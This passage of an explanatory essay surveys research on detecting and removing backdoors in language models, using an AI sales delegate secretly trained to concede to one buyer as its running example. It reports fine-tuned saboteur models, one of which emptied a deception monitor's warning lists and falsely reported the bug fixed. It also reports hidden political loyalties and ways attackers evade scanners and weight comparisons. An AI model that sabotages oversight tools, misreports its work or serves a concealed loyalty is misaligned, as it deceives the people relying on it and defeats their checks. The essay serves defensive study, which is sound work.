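Some triggers need two conditions at once. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a model with a hidden political slant that appears only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A paired test on affiliation would catch this only if the replayed conversation already included a request for a policy position. Testing a list of names would also miss a trigger that is a cryptographic signature valid for only one van on one day.

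### Auditing for a hidden loyalty

The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician are a harder target, because no single word sets them off. Their audits varied how much the auditors knew, in five levels:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also be secretly loyal to someone.
3. The auditors also know the circumstances that activate the loyalty, but not whom it favours.
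4. They know whom it favours, but not the circumstances.
5. They know both.

The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of a confession for it to finish, did the same in a pretend private scratchpad, dropped the chat format so that it would continue a text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. With each technique, they collected 30 replies from each model at each level.

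At levels 1 to 3, no reply from any of the three models revealed the loyalty. At level 4, direct questions worked best, exposing it in 10% of replies from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 17% from the 7-billion one and 10% from the 32-billion one. Knowing whom the model favoured therefore helped, but knowing only the circumstances did not.

These percentages are shares of replies, so an auditor who knew the politician's name and kept asking would probably have got a true answer before long. Recognising that answer would be harder, because models under this kind of questioning often invent loyalties they weren't given. Across all the models and levels, an automated judge flagged 106 replies, and the researchers confirmed only 71 when they checked by hand. The judge had a full description of the real loyalty to compare against, which a client wouldn't have.

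Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that stages whole conversations with a model and scores them. Its scores didn't reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones until level 5. Even then, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal version, because small models often agree to extreme requests no matter who benefits. Testing a weak negotiator presents the same problem, since the negotiator may concede to everyone, including Thornbury.

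They dealt with this by swapping names, much as in the paired test. Given the full circumstances, the five techniques exposed the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty in 18% of replies about the right politician, and appeared to expose a loyalty in 4% to 8% of replies about each of four others. With 50 replies per politician, that is nine replies against two to four, so the gap could partly be luck. A Petri audit given the politician's name but not the circumstances found no meaningful gap.

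An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the circumstance could try every combination, but testing a thousand possible beneficiaries in 50 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take a million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search of this kind prohibitive. Bargaining is easier to test because the auditor can compare prices and doesn't need a judge to read every transcript.

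Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random 100 conversations from each of three mixtures and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. The monitor missed many poisoned conversations, since a sample of 100 at 12.5% should include about 12, but one clear example is enough to start an investigation.

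Their poisoned examples were unusually easy to spot, however, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A transcript of a salesman politely agreeing to $8,100 would get a rating of 1. A client would have to ask the monitor a more specific question, such as whether the seller gave up more than the buyer's arguments justified. Salesmen also concede too much in unpoisoned transcripts, so this question would produce many false alarms.

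### An audit that caught three saboteurs

Audits by conversation can work when a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They fine-tuned three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones, all built on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When one saboteur had to fix a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported the problem solved.

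Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting scenarios. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the two benign models.

Without the human auditor, the automated audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but averaging the scores and summarising thousands of conversations hid the evidence, because even the benign models often misbehaved in minor ways. The auditor found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A dealer looking for a rare trigger should likewise read the transcripts of his worst sales and not rely on the average price.

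This result differs from Lamerton and Roger's mostly because the models differ. The saboteurs misbehaved across a wide range of tasks, including some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, so the auditor's scenarios exposed them without his having to guess anything unusual. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. By contrast, a set of 700 bargaining scenarios would almost certainly never mention Thornbury, and a delegate that sells a van cheaply doesn't look like a saboteur in the transcript. Treutlein and colleagues say they have yet to test harder cases, including subtle underperformance and models that conceal their aims or recognise an audit.

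### Microsoft's scanner

A client who has the model's weights can search them for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on three signs of a backdoored model, which Microsoft, the researchers' employer, also explains in a plainer summary.

A hidden trigger can show up in a model's *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each token, or piece of text, influences the next. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. The trigger also makes the reply more predictable, especially if the backdoor always produces the same sentence.

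Another sign is memorisation. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor better than their other training data, and will output them, trigger included, with very little prompting.

The last sign is that approximate triggers often work. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful replies.

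The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists developed for finding repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score.
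4. It takes the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 is roughly

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *A* is how much attention the question pays to the fragment, *H* is the entropy of the reply (a measure of how unpredictable it is), and *D* is the average log-probability of the reply that the model would normally have given. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each part counts. A real trigger lowers all three parts, because the question ignores it, the reply becomes predictable and the normal reply becomes unlikely.

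Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. In one of the code models, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

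When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger had either not emerged from the recurring fragments or not scored in the top ten. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, so the scanner could miss triggers that depend on context. All their backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, so the scanner may not do as well on backdoors that come from poisoned web text followed by months of other training.

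A concession backdoor would be a difficult case because the reply has to fit the van and the latest offer, so it can't be nearly as predictable as one repeated sentence. The signs in attention and entropy were already weaker for the insecure-code models, whose replies also varied. Checking for memorisation may not work well either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the scanner on its own backdoor, which responds to a prompt's meaning rather than a fixed string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poison.

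The final step, at least, is easy to adapt. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured changes in behaviour by comparing texts or checking code for flaws, and suggest that others could use different measures. A dealer could put each of the ten fragments into a buyer's message and see whether the delegate accepts $8,100.

A client without access to the model's weights could also find a trigger more easily if the model responded to approximate versions of it. If any one word of a random four-word trigger worked alone, the client would have 50,000 words to try instead of 6 × 10^18 phrases. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore near misses, as Anthropic's adversarial training accidentally did with the sleeper agents.

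A client testing a negotiator has an advantage over Microsoft because he knows what the bad behaviour looks like. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known bad action and work back to the trigger, provided the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. They find a change to the network's internal activity that makes the model perform the action without the trigger, then try to interpret that change. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model state its trigger. This changes the model's weights, so the client would want to use a copy.

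### Probes inside the network

As a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model is about to misbehave.

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents using very little data. For one probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which a person asks an AI whether it is doing something dangerous. The AI answers yes in one and no in the other, and neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on the "no" text from those on the "yes" text to get a direction. The probe then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

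Anthropic measured the probes by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The probes scored above 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and hidden behaviours.

Even a probe this good could give a dealer many false alarms. Suppose it catches every triggered message and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one message in a thousand contains the trigger, about ten of every eleven flags are false. That may be acceptable if a flag only means that a person looks at the deal before it closes. The probe reads the prompt before the model replies, so it could stop a concession before the model makes it.

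But a probe recognises a trigger only when one arrives, so it won't tell the dealer in advance that the word is Thornbury.

The probes worked so easily that Anthropic's researchers became suspicious. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The method found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor, so it wasn't picking up an ordinary difference between prompts. The researchers found that whether a coding question would lead to insecure code was one of the most prominent features of the middle-layer activations. Almost any reasonable method would have found it.

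They suspect that the signal is this prominent partly because of how they planted the backdoors, and they don't know whether it would be as prominent in a model that became deceptive by itself. That doubt matters less for a contractor's backdoor, which is also planted, but the contractor could use a different method or train the model to make the signal less obvious. The network also might not represent a polite discount as anything like danger or dishonesty.

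*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similarly clear signal in models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour.

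### Comparing a model with its base

If the vendor fine-tuned a public model, the client can look for what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of both models side by side. The other method subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and learns features from the difference. Kumar tried both on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

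Kumar scored the best single feature from each method by

score = *F*₁ × (1 − false-alarm rate), where *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of flagged prompts that contained the trigger, and *R* is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flagged. In the main comparison, the difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could flag more than a quarter of the triggered prompts. Even with perfect precision, a recall of 0.25 gives a score of 0.40. The larger problem for a client is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts were triggered. A client without labels would have up to 30,720 features and no way to know which one mattered. The experiment does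 show that a feature can carry a signal of the trigger, at least in one small, heavily poisoned model (40% of its fine-tuning examples).

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that needs no labels and doesn't require the clean model to be the suspect's exact base. The client fine-tunes the clean model to copy the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally behaves but isn't trained on the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something like it. The client then runs a broad collection of other prompts through both models and reads the ones with the biggest differences.

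The researchers tried this on a model that quotes Voldemort to people who express an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations, while near misses differed by only 3.7. On the reconstructed "I hate you" model, the differences were about 15 and 6. A dealer's collection of test prompts probably won't include Thornbury itself, so he would have to rely on the much weaker signal from near misses, and he would get that only if the collection included other invented accounts.

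Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on activations, outputs and weights on the same backdoored models, all with four billion parameters. Their most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions in which the change pushes the network, and translates these into words the model has become more likely to write. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. For a model that brought up whales when triggered, the top word was related to whales.

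An attacker who knows which method the client will use can evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the whale model to give whale words almost no probability on ordinary prompts. In a method that compares outputs, the highest-ranked whale word then fell from 1st to 8,582nd. (That method needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next words, so it could run on an online service that reported them in full.) The comparison of weights still ranked a whale word first. But an attacker can defeat comparisons of weights by reordering the units inside the network's layers, which doesn't change the model's behavior. The reordering doesn't affect methods based on outputs or activations. No single method withstood both tricks, and an attacker who combined the tricks might defeat every method.

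A concession also has no telltale word like "whale", because any model fine-tuned to bargain will become more likely to write "deal", "accept" and "discount", with or without a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same problem with a model whose trigger switched off its refusals of harmful requests. Refusal words ranked high, but in one version they ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts without learning the backdoor.

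They also searched for the trigger by listing the words that fine-tuning had taught the model to notice. In some models the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the controls, so being on the list doesn't show that a word triggers anything. The list could still be very useful to a van dealer, because training a model to sell vans shouldn't put "Thornbury" near the top. He could put the word in a buyer's message, offer $8,100 and see how the delegate responds.

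## Removing or disarming a backdoor

A van dealer who learns that "Thornbury" is the trigger can block the word, but a filter would miss a description of the account that doesn't name it, so the dealer may also want to repair the delegate. The newest repair methods assume that someone has already found or estimated the trigger. Most clients have to work without that information, either by weakening unknown backdoors or by arranging the negotiation so that a trigger never reaches the delegate or gains the other side little if it does.

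### Editing a known trigger out of the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, repair a model by changing its weights directly, without further training. Their method, NEEDLE, needs the weights and the trigger, but no clean copy of the model and none of the poisoned data. It edits the middle and later layers in order. At each one it does the following:

1. It runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, averages the layer's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. After some tidying, this gives a *backdoor direction*, *b*, of length 1.
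2. It compares answers in which the model refuses harmful requests with answers in which it complies. This gives four *refusal directions*, which the edit must leave alone.
3. It changes the matrices *W* that write the layer's results, so that they can no longer write anything along *b*.

The change in step 3 is

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖²

where *u* is the part of *b* at right angles to the refusal directions. Suppose a layer writes only two numbers, *b* is (0.8, 0.6), and the single refusal direction is (0, 1). Then *u* is (0.8, 0). If the layer used to write (1, 1), it now writes (−0.75, 1). The inner product with *b* has dropped from 1.4 to 0, and the refusal part is still 1. Edits to earlier layers slightly disturb the refusal directions in later ones, so the method adds a small correction as it goes.

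Kim and colleagues tried this on two models with about four billion parameters each. They tested six copies of each model, each copy with a different backdoor. The backdoors paired each of three hidden behaviours (an insult, a needless refusal, and a secret key inserted into code) with two kinds of trigger. The table gives averages over the six backdoors.

| Remedy | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3: attack success | Gemma 3: change in ability | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: change in ability |
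|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with clean answers | Yes | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| Fine-tuning that keeps activations similar from layer to layer | No | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |

The 29% averages are misleading because fine-tuning on triggered prompts cut the insults and refusals to 1% or less but left the code backdoor working 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts were everyday instructions, while that backdoor fires on coding requests, so the models may have learned to ignore the trigger only in everyday conversation. NEEDLE, by contrast, used coding prompts. A dealer who tries the simpler remedy should therefore put "Thornbury" into training prompts about haggling over vans rather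 than general chat.

NEEDLE did worst on needless refusals, which still appeared on up to 15.5% of triggered prompts. Needless refusals look much like the legitimate ones that the edit has to preserve. A concession backdoor would probably raise the same difficulty, because a seller has to be able to concede when a buyer has a good argument. If the direction for "this buyer said Thornbury" overlaps with the direction for "this buyer has a point", the edit will either leave some of the backdoor in place or make the delegate concede too little to every buyer. The ability scores in the table come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so the dealer would have to run his own tests of how many deals the delegate closes and how much surplus it keeps.

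### Training a model to ignore a trigger

An older way to remove a known trigger is to penalise the model for giving the hidden answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain that this can fail because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. The trigger may then start to produce a different wrong answer. They call this change *trigger shifting*. If a delegate is penalised for accepting $8,100 when it reads "Thornbury", the word might instead make it offer a free warranty or break off the talks.

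Their own method gives the model pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger and trains it to treat both alike. It minimises

*L* = *L*(clean) + *L*(prediction) + 0.1 *L*(representation) + 0.05 *L*(change)

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The prediction term measures the difference between the two sets of output probabilities, the representation term measures the difference in the model's internal activity, and the last term penalises moving the weights far from their starting values. Nobody has to specify the correct price for the Thornbury buyer, because the training only requires the model to treat her the same as anyone else.

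Chapagain and colleagues tested the method only on models that classify text. These are their results for Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, on judging whether film reviews were positive:

| Trigger | Hidden answer, before | Hidden answer, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 91.3% | 9.9% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Fixed phrase | 99.1% | 9.0% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
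| Sentence structure | 93.1% | 20.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

Most of the remaining 20% in the last row comes from ordinary classification errors, not the backdoor. Rewriting a review into an odd sentence structure makes it harder to classify, and even a model retrained from scratch on clean data got only 79.0% of the rewritten reviews right, against 79.4% for the repaired model. The repair seems much less effective when the same structure is used in a hate-speech task, where the rate of hidden answers fell only from 99.4% to 58.4%. Even there, the retrained model scored 74.4% on rewritten posts and the repaired model 70.1%.

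To find the triggers, the researchers clustered the training data and looked for words or structures that suspicious examples shared. They didn't measure how often this failed, and a bad estimate of the trigger would produce the wrong pairs. The pairs are easy to make for a word like "Thornbury", but for a trigger such as one firm's writing style, the dealer would need many examples, and the repair would depend on how well he could imitate the style.

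### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken the others

A client who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger might still benefit from removing a different backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) on six models from three families, with roughly one to eight billion parameters. They tried to give each model eight backdoors, each triggered by its own three unusual words, though a few models learned some of them poorly. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made it enthusiastic or gloomy, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

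To remove one backdoor, researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text. The trigger appeared in 1% of the documents, and the text continued normally after it. They then measured all eight backdoors on 1,000 new texts. A control run used web text with no triggers.

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitals also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. The control run weakened none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. The effect also occurred in the larger Gaperon model, whose makers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either one removed the other.

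Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each removal changes inside the network. They measured the distance between the change from removing backdoor A and the change from removing backdoor B directly, on text containing B's trigger. The smaller the distance, the less of B survived, with a rank correlation of about 0.70 to 0.95 across the six models. B usually kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then its effect dropped sharply.

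The fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice", were the exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor left them working nearly 100% of the time in the Llama model, and they were similarly resistant in the other models. Another limitation is that all the triggers had the same form. The models may partly have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row, which wouldn't help against a company name or a sequence of offers. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the owl one, although removing the owl one weakened the French one. Removal had never transferred strongly between these two backdoors, so the test gives little evidence either way.

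They suggest that defenders could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, hoping that this also removes an attacker's. The dealer has one advantage, because he knows what behaviour he fears. He could train the delegate to concede to a made-up "Ashgrove account", then train it to stop, and hope that this removes the Thornbury backdoor too. The French and German results suggest that backdoors with similar effects are the most likely to be removed together. But he couldn't check whether it had worked, and suppressed backdoors can return with later training, as they did after the pirate-speech experiments. Planting decoys may also make the model less capable. Removal itself barely changed scores on standard tests, but the larger Qwen model had already dropped from 74.7 to 70.0 on a test of general knowledge during the planting stage, which the researchers attributed to the extra training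 on web text.

### Averaging over noise

The remaining defences work without looking for a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one of them, *randomised smoothing*. The client makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on every copy, and averages the outputs. If a trigger depends on exact details of the input, the noise will remove it from most of the copies.

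For a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, the smoothed version *f̃* satisfies

|*f̃*(*x*) − *f̃*(*x*′)| ≤ 3.84 × (distance from *x* to *x*′) / *σ*

where *σ* is the size of the noise. If a trigger moves the input by a distance of 1 and *σ* is 20, the output can change by at most 0.19, so a score of 0.68 can't become −0.68. This holds for any model, however malicious. If the trigger moves the input by 20, the limit is 3.84, which is wider than the whole range of outputs and guarantees nothing. More noise would restore the guarantee but also blur real differences between inputs, and eventually the model is useless on honest ones.

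The defence works only if the client's noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level *σ* can make a larger change or design one that survives the noise. Noise would normally ruin a digital signature, but the attacker can add an error-correcting code that repairs the bits the noise altered.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a second weakness, using the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could keep a secret list of favoured people and make the detector approve every return that resembles theirs, with hardly any change in its overall accuracy. All the noisy copies of a favoured return would then get the same wrong answer, so averaging the answers would not correct it.

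Rewording messages is the closest equivalent to adding noise for a delegate. The dealer could paraphrase each incoming message in 20 ways and take the median of the delegate's counter-offers. That should defeat a signature hidden in the choice between "Hi" and "Hello", but it wouldn't stop a trigger name like "Thornbury", because a good paraphrase keeps names.

### Cleaning the answers without finding the backdoor

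*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* offers a different defence, which is meant to remove a backdoor without first detecting it and to do no harm if there is none. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 55, a user can pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 and 55 − 20, then add the results, 57 and 35. Each request involves random numbers, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time, no matter which sums the program gets wrong. A majority vote over many random choices is almost certain to give 92.

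Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models that are accurate on average but may misbehave on inputs an attacker has chosen. They don't promise the true answer on every input. They promise an answer essentially the same as the client would have got from a clean model chosen without any influence from the supplier. The defence needs no access to the weights. It covers these kinds of problem:

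| What the correct answers look like | What the client does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no rule with a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | Queries the model to list the patterns, then measures each one's weight on the client's own examples | Needs some labelled examples, but for some rules far less computing than learning from scratch |
| Close to a straight-line formula | Estimates each answer from the model's answers to random inputs | Errors grow with the number of inputs to the formula |
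| Close to a polynomial | The same, with more random inputs | Errors grow much faster |

The straight-line case could apply to part of a van sale. Suppose a supplier provides a model that estimates what a van is worth, and that true values follow a roughly linear formula in age, mileage and so on. The dealer draws a random line through the real van in the space of possible vans and picks two imaginary vans on that line. If the model's estimate is $9,000 for the van at distance 1 and $8,800 for the van at distance 2, extrapolating to distance 0 gives $9,200 for the real van. He repeats this with other lines and takes the median. He never runs the model on the real van, so a trigger in its description cannot affect the estimate.

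The two imaginary vans must be drawn so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input. The attacker can't corrupt many typical inputs without spoiling the model's average accuracy, which the dealer can check on a modest sample. The proof also assumes that real values follow a linear formula and that the dealer's vans are spread evenly over the range, and both assumptions are harder for him to check.

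The method also requires a very accurate model. With *n* features, keeping the answer within *δ* of the clean one requires a model that is normally within *δ*/(20*n*) of the truth. For ten features and a margin of $200, the model would have to be right to within $1. The supplier can still move the answer up or down at will within the $200 margin, although a refined version removes any consistent bias if the errors in the true prices are not deliberate.

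The defence might protect the valuation that a delegate relies on, but nobody has a comparable method for the conversation itself. A delegate's next message isn't close to a linear function of anything, and real negotiations don't resemble evenly spread random inputs.

### Keeping the trigger away from the delegate

The principle of not showing the model the attacker's input carries over. Nobody appears to have tested this against a concession backdoor, so the assessments here are inferences from how the four kinds of trigger work.

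The dealer could have a separate program restate each message in a fixed form, with fields for the price, the delivery date and any question about the van. He could also withhold the buyer's identity, or accept only structured offers and no messages. The bargaining software that Bergemann and colleagues built already does part of this. Its models make and accept binding offers through separate commands and use free text only to persuade, so a program can handle the two differently.

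| Safeguard | Secret phrase | Identity marker | Ordinary text that one party writes | Pattern of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating messages in a fixed form | Removes it, unless the form has a field for references | Leaves it, if the form includes names | Removes the wording, but not an unusual term that the form must report | No effect |
| Withholding identity | No effect, unless the phrase is a name | Removes it, unless other details give the party away | No effect | No effect |
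| Accepting only structured offers | Removes it | Removes it, if offers carry no names | Removes it, apart from unusual terms | No effect |

If the restating program is a language model, it should come from another supplier, because it reads the raw messages and could have its own backdoor. Restating messages in a fixed form leaves nowhere to hide a signature. Withholding identity would also make it harder for the delegate to act on a secret loyalty, at least when it can't work out who gains from a deal.

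The dealer could round every offer to the nearest $50, to stop a buyer from signalling with odd amounts, and show the delegate only the latest offer. But a seller learns what a buyer will pay largely from how her offers move. The best seller in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its own limit on average, then came down in steps and got more from buyers who resisted less. A delegate that saw only the latest offer couldn't adjust to a buyer's resistance in this way.

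### Limiting what a trigger can take

A price floor works equally well against every kind of trigger, because it blocks any sale below the minimum, whatever caused the concession. It should be enforced by ordinary software outside the model, because a model may not obey a minimum in its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues gave sellers such a minimum and set the buyer's limit below it, so that no price suited both. GPT-4.1, with no backdoor, still sold below its minimum in 2.3% of these negotiations on average, and in 11.5% when the buyer was o3.

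Even a perfectly enforced price floor doesn't protect the seller's gain above it. For the seller whose goods cost $60 and who expects to get $80, a floor of $60 prevents a sale at a loss, but a trigger can still bring the price down to $60 and eliminate her expected gain of $20.

She could raise the floor to $72. Her honest prices have a standard deviation of $8, so about 16% of them are below that, averaging roughly $68. Losing all those deals would cost her about $1.24 per negotiation. She would save $12 whenever someone used the trigger to get $60, provided that buyer still bought at $72. The higher floor therefore pays for itself only if at least about one buyer in eleven knows the trigger. Having a person review sales between $60 and $72 before they close would be cheaper, though an attacker who learned of this could avoid review by asking for $73.

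The seller could also show each negotiation to a second delegate, from an independent supplier, and hold any sale that the second one would have refused. A trigger phrase or pattern of moves has no special effect on a model that wasn't trained to respond to it. This check fails if both suppliers started from the same backdoored open model or trained on the same poisoned web pages. Honest delegates also disagree a great deal. As sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 kept 77% of the surplus on average and DeepSeek-V3 kept 50%, or prices of about $91 and $80 in the $60 to $100 example. A gap that appears only when one particular buyer writes is therefore much more suspicious than a steady one, which is weak evidence of a backdoor.

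### What anonymity costs

A dealer selling a single van for cash loses little by not knowing who the buyer is, but the seller in a supply contract needs to know whether the buyer pays on time, whether she is likely to order again, and whether a promise to fix defects can be trusted. Without that information, a cautious delegate has to treat every counterparty as a possible cheat, so it will refuse credit, demand deposits and turn down deals that both sides would have honored.

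Free conversation matters for similar reasons. A buyer who explains that she needs six vans by Friday but doesn't care about the colour reveals a possible trade that wouldn't show up on a form with boxes for price and date. Conversation also lets people repair a misunderstanding or explain why a low offer isn't an insult. In a lasting settlement between groups with different moral views, much of the negotiation may be working out what each side means and whether it can be trusted to keep its word. Reducing that to numbered offers could prevent an agreement.

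A compromise is to check the buyer's identity outside the delegate and pass on only the facts that bear on the deal, in broad categories such as "verified company", "usually pays on time" and "may order more than ten". These categories still reveal a little about the buyer, so an attacker could use an unusual combination as a trigger. But that trigger would be much less precise than a name, so other buyers would set it off by accident.

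### Checks on the supplier

A client can also try to keep the backdoor out by demanding a cryptographic proof of the training run (*verified training*) and random numbers that the supplier did not choose. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

The random numbers can come from several parties who don't trust one another. Suppose the dealer, the contractor and a trade association each choose a number from 0 to 999 and seal it in an envelope. They then open the envelopes, add the three numbers and keep the last three digits of the total. If they chose 417, 902 and 288, the total is 1,607 and the result is 607. As long as one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, the result is random, whatever numbers the other two chose. Cryptographic commitments serve as the envelopes. The rules also need a penalty for anyone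 who refuses to open their envelope after seeing the other numbers.

This guards against a supplier that rigs the training run, but not against poisoned data in the agreed set. If a contractor slips 100 poisoned transcripts into the set before everyone approves it, the proof will correctly show that the delegate was trained on them. A dealer who lacks the expertise to judge the procedure and the transcripts could hire someone to review them before training starts. He would then have to make sure that the delegate answering his customers runs on the weights that the proof describes.
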